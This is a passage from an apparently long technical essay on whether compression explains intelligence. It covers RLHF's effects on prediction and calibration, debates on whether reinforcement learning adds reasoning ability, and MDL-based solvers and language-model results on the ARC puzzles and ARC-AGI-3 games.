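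The other limit is that the formula applies to each prompt separately. If the rewards concern only conversations, the ideal post-trained model would predict an encyclopedia article exactly as well as before. If a real model predicts the article worse, the cause must be how training works in practice, where changing a network's parameters for one purpose can affect everything else it does.

### Measuring the loss in real models

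Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found a loss of this wider kind in *Predicting vs. Acting*. They tested pretrained Llama 2 and OLMo models and RLHF versions of them on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent BBC news, and conversations with chatbots. The RLHF versions consistently predicted the text worse, even in the conversations, which resemble what they had learned to produce. They still did worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each collection, so the loss wasn't easy to reverse.

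A model might get a worse log loss just by being overconfident, even if it ranks the possible next words correctly. To check this, Li and colleagues had Llama 2 predict the last word of stories and counted how many wrong words it ranked above the right one.

| Model | Right on first guess | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, pretrained | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| 7 billion parameters, RLHF | 56.7% | 10.0 |
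| 70 billion parameters, pretrained | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70 billion parameters, RLHF | 66.5% | 8.6 |

The larger model lost little accuracy on its first guess, but both models ranked the words worse, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

Li and colleagues think that RLHF trades some of a model's predictive ability for the ability to plan, because anticipating later text helps a model write long, coherent answers. When they collected 100 answers to the same prompt, the RLHF answers often shared long passages in the same order, with varied wording in between. On average, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60% of the answers. The researchers call these shared passages anchor spans and compare them to an outline. The pretrained models' answers had no such structure, even after adjusting for how varied the wording was overall. The RLHF models also predicted their own text with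 much higher confidence, assigning the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9.

Li and colleagues argue that a model of fixed size will always face some trade-off between predicting and acting, because an agent has to reduce uncertainty about its own future, while a predictor has to preserve the real uncertainty in other people's text. This is plausible for a single network, but prediction and action don't conflict in general. AIXI avoids the trade-off because its planner chooses actions without changing its predictor. Li and colleagues also suggest a system that uses a pretrained model for predicting and a separate one for acting.

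*Information Capacity* (2025) finds that post-training makes language models worse at compressing plain text, and that the loss is greater in the latest models, which go through more elaborate post-training. The comparison is imperfect because some of the "pretrained" models had already seen instruction examples.

*zip2zip++* (October 2026) reports that, for models that read text in a compressed form, an extra stage of training on raw text improved prediction but lowered scores on school mathematics problems. More instruction training then recovered some of the lost mathematics score but reversed most of the gain in prediction. Without the extra stage, four times as much instruction training improved both, raising the mathematics score from 62.3% to 67.2% and reducing the code length of Wikipedia text from about 0.75 to 0.73 bits per byte. These were single runs, but they suggest that training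 can sometimes improve both usefulness and compression.

### Certainty where a spread of answers is better

A predictor is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Log loss encourages calibration, but a reward for right answers doesn't. Suppose that, on the evidence, answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. If the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always answers A, it is right with probability 0.6. The reward therefore favours putting all the probability on A, which is more certainty than the evidence justifies.

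GPT-4 was an early example. According to Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, a summary of OpenAI's measurements, the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after RLHF, though its accuracy hardly changed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) concludes that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining, since the pretrained and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions.

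*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one model. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than the third, which was also trained on judgements about which of two replies was better. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than the pretrained ones at every size tested.

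Results for models trained to reason are mixed too. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports good calibration on two older tests and much worse calibration on three newer ones. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), models' confidence in their answers to mathematics problems differed from their accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on average, and training with rewards for correct answers increased their overconfidence. Post-training can harm calibration, but the harm isn't inevitable. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reduced it with further training designed to improve calibration.

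Some tasks need a spread of answers. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama 3.1 and four post-trained versions of it for random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The pretrained model slightly favoured 7, while Meta's post-trained version answered 7 most of the time. In lists of ten numbers, the pretrained model repeated numbers about as often as a random process would, but the post-trained versions tended to avoid repeats, as people do.

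Being predictable is a disadvantage in games such as rock-paper-scissors. West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. They also tested hide-and-seek with seven hiding places. The table shows wins minus losses, as a percentage of rounds, for the models with 70 billion parameters.

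| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| Pretrained model | −15 | 51 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −21 | 6 |
| Meta's post-trained version | −50 | −38 |

In a small contest with human judges, the pretrained models also wrote the most original poems, while the post-trained models wrote more pleasant poems. "Perform better" therefore means better at the tasks that developers reward. Presumably none of the models had been rewarded for beating an opponent who could exploit a pattern in their behavior. Such rewards would give an agent a reason to become less predictable.

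### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Defenders of the prediction view can accept all this and reply that the knowledge still came from prediction. In the worked example, the pretrained model could already write the helpful reply, and the reward only made it do so more often. If this is true in general, post-training selects among abilities the model learned from prediction.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on models trained with rewards for correct answers, as checked by a computer. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, then tested it on 821 others and on an easier set called MATH500.

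| Training steps | Olympiad-style, one attempt | Olympiad-style, 256 attempts | MATH500, one attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The trained model did far better with one attempt, but the original model usually did slightly better with 256. For example, suppose the original model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate for one attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But in 256 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

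On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original model's success. On another test, it solved 25 problems that it usually got wrong, and the researchers found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already available in the originals. Part of their evidence is that the original model predicted the trained model's solutions well, but they checked this on only two problems.

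*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) also supports the idea of selection. It finds that reinforcement learning mostly changes a few critical tokens, which steer the model toward reasoning it could already do.

The formula does not explain the decline over many attempts, because under it every correct solution becomes more likely and no problem should become harder to solve. Yet *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning makes the original model's solutions less likely whether they are right or wrong. Training seems to concentrate on a few successful solutions and neglect other correct ones. The score over 128 attempts fell considerably when Yue and colleagues added a weak penalty for moving away from the original model, although one might expect such a penalty to help.

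Several replies argue that the result depends on the task. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning adds ability, measured over 128 attempts, if pretraining covered the task thinly and the practice problems are just beyond what the model can reliably do. Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily.

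The order of training may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised the model's score on school mathematics problems when it had one attempt at each, but lowered its score when it had 32. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, both scores rose. The order can't fully explain the disagreement, because Yue and colleagues also started from pretrained models in their mathematics tests.

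*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can give a model reasoning abilities it lacked by making it more reliable at simpler steps it could already sometimes do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost never produce a solution. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 36% of the time.

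Whether an ability was "already there" is therefore partly a matter of degree. Selecting a reply with a probability of one in five takes about 2.3 bits of information, while selecting one with a probability of one in a million takes about 20. Selection explains most of the first case but very little of the second, where the rewards supplied much of the information the model needed. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, which is why they limited the number of attempts. They leave open whether much more reinforcement learning, or training in which a model acts repeatedly and learns from the results, would take the model further beyond the original.

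They did find one method that clearly expanded what a model could solve. A model that learned to predict the written reasoning of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than the original model, however many attempts each was allowed. The model gained this ability through prediction but, as in chess, it learned from a system that had developed its own skill through reinforcement learning.

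How well a model predicts also affects how much it gains from rewards. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained chess models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games, then on written reasoning, and finally with rewards for solving puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, pretraining loss was a good guide to final performance, and models that had trained on more games improved faster. The same pattern appeared in a mathematics model. Log loss before post-training can therefore help estimate how well a model could perform afterwards, even if its log loss after post-training is a poor guide to its usefulness. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly doubts that today's reward training could produce advanced reasoning in GPT-2, a 2019 model that predicts text much less accurately than current models.

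## Can compression produce efficient learning on unfamiliar puzzles?

Language models train on far more text than anyone could read, so their success doesn't show that compression helps a system learn from little data. ARC, Chollet's collection of grid puzzles, is a better test because each puzzle comes with only about three examples. If the shortest description of those examples usually contains the right rule, a system that compresses well could also acquire skills efficiently. The minimum description length (MDL) principle would then connect the two rival measures of intelligence, compression and efficient skill acquisition.

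### A small puzzle, counted in bits

Each example in an ARC puzzle is a pair of grids, an input and an output, with cells in up to ten colours. The solver has to infer the rule that turns inputs into outputs, apply it to a new input and get every cell right.

A puzzle might give three examples on 5 × 5 grids. Each input is black except for three blue cells and one green cell. Each output is the same, except that the blue cells are red. In the examples, the blue cells all happen to be in the top four rows, but the test input has one in the bottom row.

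Suppose the language for writing rules has 32 operations, so naming one takes 5 bits. Naming a colour takes 3.3 bits. If a rule gets a cell wrong, correcting it takes 8 bits, for the cell's position and its colour. (The table leaves out the few bits needed to say how many corrections there are.)

| Description of the three outputs | Bits for the rule | Bits for cells or corrections | Total | Answer to the test |
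|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every cell | 0 | 249 | 249 | None |
| Copy the input | 5 | 72 | 77 | Wrong, blue cells stay blue |
| Turn every coloured cell red | 8 | 24 | 32 | Wrong, the green cell turns red |
| Turn blue cells red | 12 | 0 | 12 | Right |
| Turn blue cells red in the top four rows | 19 | 0 | 19 | Wrong, the bottom blue cell stays blue |

The 8-bit rule is shorter than the right one, but its three corrections take more bits than it saves. The 19-bit rule fits the examples perfectly, so its only disadvantage is its length. Solomonoff's weighting would initially give the right rule about 160 times as much weight as the 19-bit one.

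### Describing grids as objects

*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (Ferré, 2021) applies the minimum description length (MDL) principle to ARC puzzles. During a year of development, Ferré's solver went from solving 5 of the 400 training puzzles, which developers are meant to study, to solving 29. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (Ferré, 2023) describes a stronger version.

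This solver describes grids as coloured shapes on a background. Its model of a puzzle has one part for the inputs and another for the outputs. Each part records what all the examples have in common and leaves blanks for what varies. The output part can fill its blanks from the input, for instance with the colour of the larger square.

In one puzzle, each input has a small square on top of a larger one. The output shows only the larger square's area, with the two colours swapped. The solver's model takes 169 bits to describe. Given the model, each input grid takes about 79 more bits, and the outputs take none because they follow entirely from the inputs, which means the puzzle is solved.

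To find a model, the solver starts with blank grids and tries many small additions. It keeps the one that shortens the total description most, and repeats until no addition shortens it further. This works because even a partial description saves bits, so the solver gets feedback long before it reaches an answer. Finding one rectangle, for example, already shortens the description. In one minute per puzzle, the solver made 19 additions on average, while some rival programs could search only three or four operations deep.

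The solver found the right answer to 96 of the 400 training puzzles, in 4.6 seconds on average, but to only 23 of the 400 harder evaluation puzzles. It usually failed on the evaluation puzzles because it couldn't find a model that fitted all the examples, not because MDL chose the wrong one. It found such a model for only 32 puzzles, and 23 of those models gave the right answer to the test. Allowing two minutes instead of one didn't help, which suggests that the solver often lacked the shapes and functions to express the rule. *MADIL* describes later extensions, including collections of objects and a less greedy search.

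The plain principle needed two adjustments. With only about three examples, a detailed model may not save enough bits to offset the bits needed to describe it, so Ferré counted each example ten times. He also found that compressing the examples could make a model too specific. If every example input is ten rows high, the shortest description will include that fact, and the model will then fail on a test input with twelve rows. This is a mild case of Chollet's complaint that compressing the past leaves a system unprepared for the future. Ferré added a second stage that counts only the bits needed for the outputs given the inputs, and removes details that don't help to predict the outputs. Of the 102 training puzzles for which the solver had a model that fitted the examples, this raised the number it got right from 91 to 94.

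### A network that learns from one puzzle

Ferré chose the shapes and functions by hand. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu use a neural network instead. Their system, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters, millions of times fewer than a large language model. It has no pretraining and starts each puzzle with random parameters. It then trains for 2,000 steps on that puzzle alone, which takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

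The network turns a set of random numbers, z, into colour probabilities for every cell of every grid, including the unknown answer. To see how this relates to compression, imagine sending someone the puzzle. You could send the network's parameters, the values of z, and corrections to make the known grids come out exactly right. CompressARC minimises

KL(distribution of z, standard bell curve) + log loss on the known grids.

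The first term is the number of bits needed to specify z, and the second is the length of the corrections. Specifying a number that can take any typical value from the bell curve takes no bits, while specifying one that has to be 1, give or take 0.1, takes 3.3 bits. The two terms play much the same roles as the rule and the corrections in the small puzzle. The loss doesn't cover the answer grid, so the network fills it in using what it has learned from describing the other grids. The system records the network's answers throughout training and submits roughly the two most frequent as its guesses.

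In one puzzle, light blue lines divide each grid into nine boxes. The corner boxes should be black, the middle one magenta, and the side boxes a colour that depends on their direction from the centre. After 50 steps of training, the network's answers contained the light blue lines. After 200 they had blobs of colour within the lines, and after 350 the side boxes had the right colours. By the end, only four of the 18 arrays of numbers in z still held information. That information included the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

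However, in some repeat runs, compression removed the information from one of those four arrays early, and the network then usually failed to find the answer.

CompressARC solved 34.75% of the training puzzles and 20% of the evaluation puzzles. Most of the gain came early, with 15% of the evaluation puzzles solved after 500 steps. With 1,000 guesses per puzzle, it would have solved 33.75% of the evaluation puzzles, so it often produced the right answer but didn't choose it. ARC Prize gave the work third place in its 2025 paper awards.

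### How much of the success comes from compression

In an accompanying article, also called *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu say their results are evidence that lossless compression is "sufficient to produce intelligent behavior". The results are impressive, but they don't establish that compression is sufficient.

The loss doesn't count the bits needed to encode the network's parameters. Even at one bit each, the 76,000 parameters would take more than three times as many bits as seven of the largest ARC grids stored cell by cell, so a complete message would be longer than the puzzle. Liao and Gu call the omission "somewhat reckless" and suggest that including the parameters in the loss might improve the results. They also describe a puzzle in which information disappeared from z without changing the answer, and they believe the parameters had memorised it. If so, the measured code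 became shorter because the information had moved into the parameters, which the loss leaves out.

The paper has no ablation study, which would remove one component at a time to measure what each contributes. The closest thing is a comparison with a U-Net, a standard image network, which was also trained only on the target puzzle and solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. This shows that training just any network on a single puzzle isn't enough. But the U-Net differed from CompressARC in both design and loss, so we can't tell which made the difference. A better test would be to run CompressARC's network without the penalty on z, and then a more ordinary network with the penalty.

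The network's design matters. Rotating or reflecting a puzzle's grids, reordering its examples or exchanging its colours doesn't change how the network treats it, so the network has to use bits to single out a direction or a colour. Some layers shift a grid by one cell, and others carry information along a line. Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to improve this design, and they believe that particular layers give the system particular abilities. It can crop a grid, fill gaps and join dots with lines, but it can't count, rotate a shape, tell whether a shape is connected, or repeat an operation many times. When a puzzle required extending a pattern from the edge to the middle, the system did so correctly for a short distance and then guessed.

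### Asking language models for short programs

A large language model can already use a programming language with loops, arithmetic and many other features, so it might be able to write short descriptions directly. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gave models a sequence of bytes and asked for the shortest program that prints it.

One example is a 74-byte sequence made of arbitrary numbers, three evenly spaced runs and a repeated section. Storing it outright takes 592 bits, and gzip can't shorten it. Arithmetic coding with a language model's probabilities reduces it to 416 bits, while a program that generates it takes 320 bits, more than half of which list the arbitrary numbers.

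The researchers tested models on real text, audio and DNA, usually in pieces of 128 bytes, and on synthetic sequences made by running random programs. They also trained their own model, SeqCoder, on a million pairs of synthetic programs and sequences. The last column gives the average size of a correct program relative to the size of the same data compressed with gzip.

| Model | Correct programs, real text | Correct programs, synthetic data | Size relative to gzip, synthetic data |
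|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 6.5% | 33.3% | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 44.7% | 1.65 |
| SeqCoder, 8 billion parameters | 0.0% | 92.5% | 0.56 |

GPT-4o's results on real data look better than they are, because over 95% of the correct programs that researchers sampled from it and Llama simply contained the data. Some of this may be unavoidable, since nobody knows whether a short piece of audio or text has a much shorter program. But the synthetic sequences did have simple patterns, and GPT-4o still failed to reproduce more than half of them. o1-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, did about as well as GPT-4o.

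These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the scores show that assigning good probabilities to data is a different skill from finding a short program that generates it. A low log loss on text doesn't guarantee that a model can state the regularities it uses.

### Who decides what counts as short

SeqCoder did well on sequences from its own generator and failed on everything else. Its programs were short in a language that the researchers had designed for those sequences. With only three examples, the answer to the small puzzle also depends on the language used to write the rules. If a single 5-bit operation meant "turn blue cells red in the top four rows", this wrong rule would be shorter than the right one, which takes 12 bits. A fourth example with a blue cell in the bottom row would add an 8-bit correction to the wrong rule, making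 it longer than the right one at 13 bits.

The invariance theorem is little help with descriptions this short. Ferré's whole model of the two squares took only 169 bits.

Chollet would count the language as prior knowledge, and Ferré accepts this. Ferré points out that adding more hand-written operations may raise a solver's score but makes it less intelligent by Chollet's measure. His own solver used 30. The winner of a 2020 competition used 142, along with a search that computed millions of grids per puzzle. It got about 21% of the secret test grids right.

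MDL can also account for these priors if the total includes the description of the language. Liao and Gu defend their elaborate network on these grounds, because a program that printed all the puzzles would define the network only once. For example, a 100,000-bit definition used for 400 puzzles would shorten the program if it saved more than 250 bits per puzzle. A solver would then score well if it covered many new puzzles with little built-in knowledge, which is much of what Chollet wants. But neither Ferré nor Liao and Gu counted the bits for their own designs, so nobody knows whether their systems would score well.

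### What the best scores measure

Systems with vast prior training score much higher. In 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a partly secret set of the original puzzles, which *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* says cost over $200 per puzzle. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a best competition score of 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost and treats the relationship as a key measure of efficiency, but the cost of running a model doesn't include the cost of training it.

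ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with short games that have no instructions. The player has to explore to find out what the controls do, how the game works and what the goal is. The games therefore test the player's ability to gather data, which compressing a fixed file does not require.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is

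(human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. The score counts only actions that change the game, so an AI can think for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

In March, the best model scored 0.37%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra used the standard harness, the software that connects every model to the games in the same way. With this harness, a model keeps only its own notes from one action to the next. With a second harness that preserved its hidden reasoning and summarised long histories, Astra scored up to 99.9%.

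Memory also made a large difference to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI used similar settings. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the fair comparison as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

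Astra's notes are the closest thing to MDL in these results. ARC Prize says that Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", recording objects, rules and plans in a shorthand it invented. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote one program to search for routes through a maze and another to compare its predictions with what happened. But nobody has measured whether shorter notes led to better play. The higher score with preserved reasoning suggests that the notes alone left out information Astra needed later.

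With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize concludes that Astra has surpassed people in action efficiency. It doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

Action efficiency measures experience during the game, while Chollet's formula also counts relevant knowledge from before it. Suppose playing a game well takes 1,000 bits of information. If a model starts with 900 and a person with 600, the model has to learn only 100 from the game and the person 400. The model would probably need fewer actions, but prior knowledge and experience add up to 1,000 bits for both.

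ARC-AGI-3 is meant to limit this advantage by using unfamiliar games that require only basic ideas about objects, space and number. Earlier models' mistakes suggest that prior training can even hurt performance. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 mistook new games for Tetris, Breakout and others from their training data, then wasted actions following the wrong rules. Astra therefore needed more than memories of old games to succeed, but its score can't show how much of its speed comes from a better way of learning and how much from prior knowledge.

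Code length has the same limitation. If you count only the bits a model needs to predict a new game, you leave out all its earlier training. If you use sequential coding from the beginning of pretraining, you include that training, but the bits needed to learn one game become a negligible part of the total for trillions of tokens. CompressARC has no pretraining, so its 20% score is more informative about learning from a few examples than a much higher score from a model trained on the internet. However, its designers had studied 400 similar puzzles.
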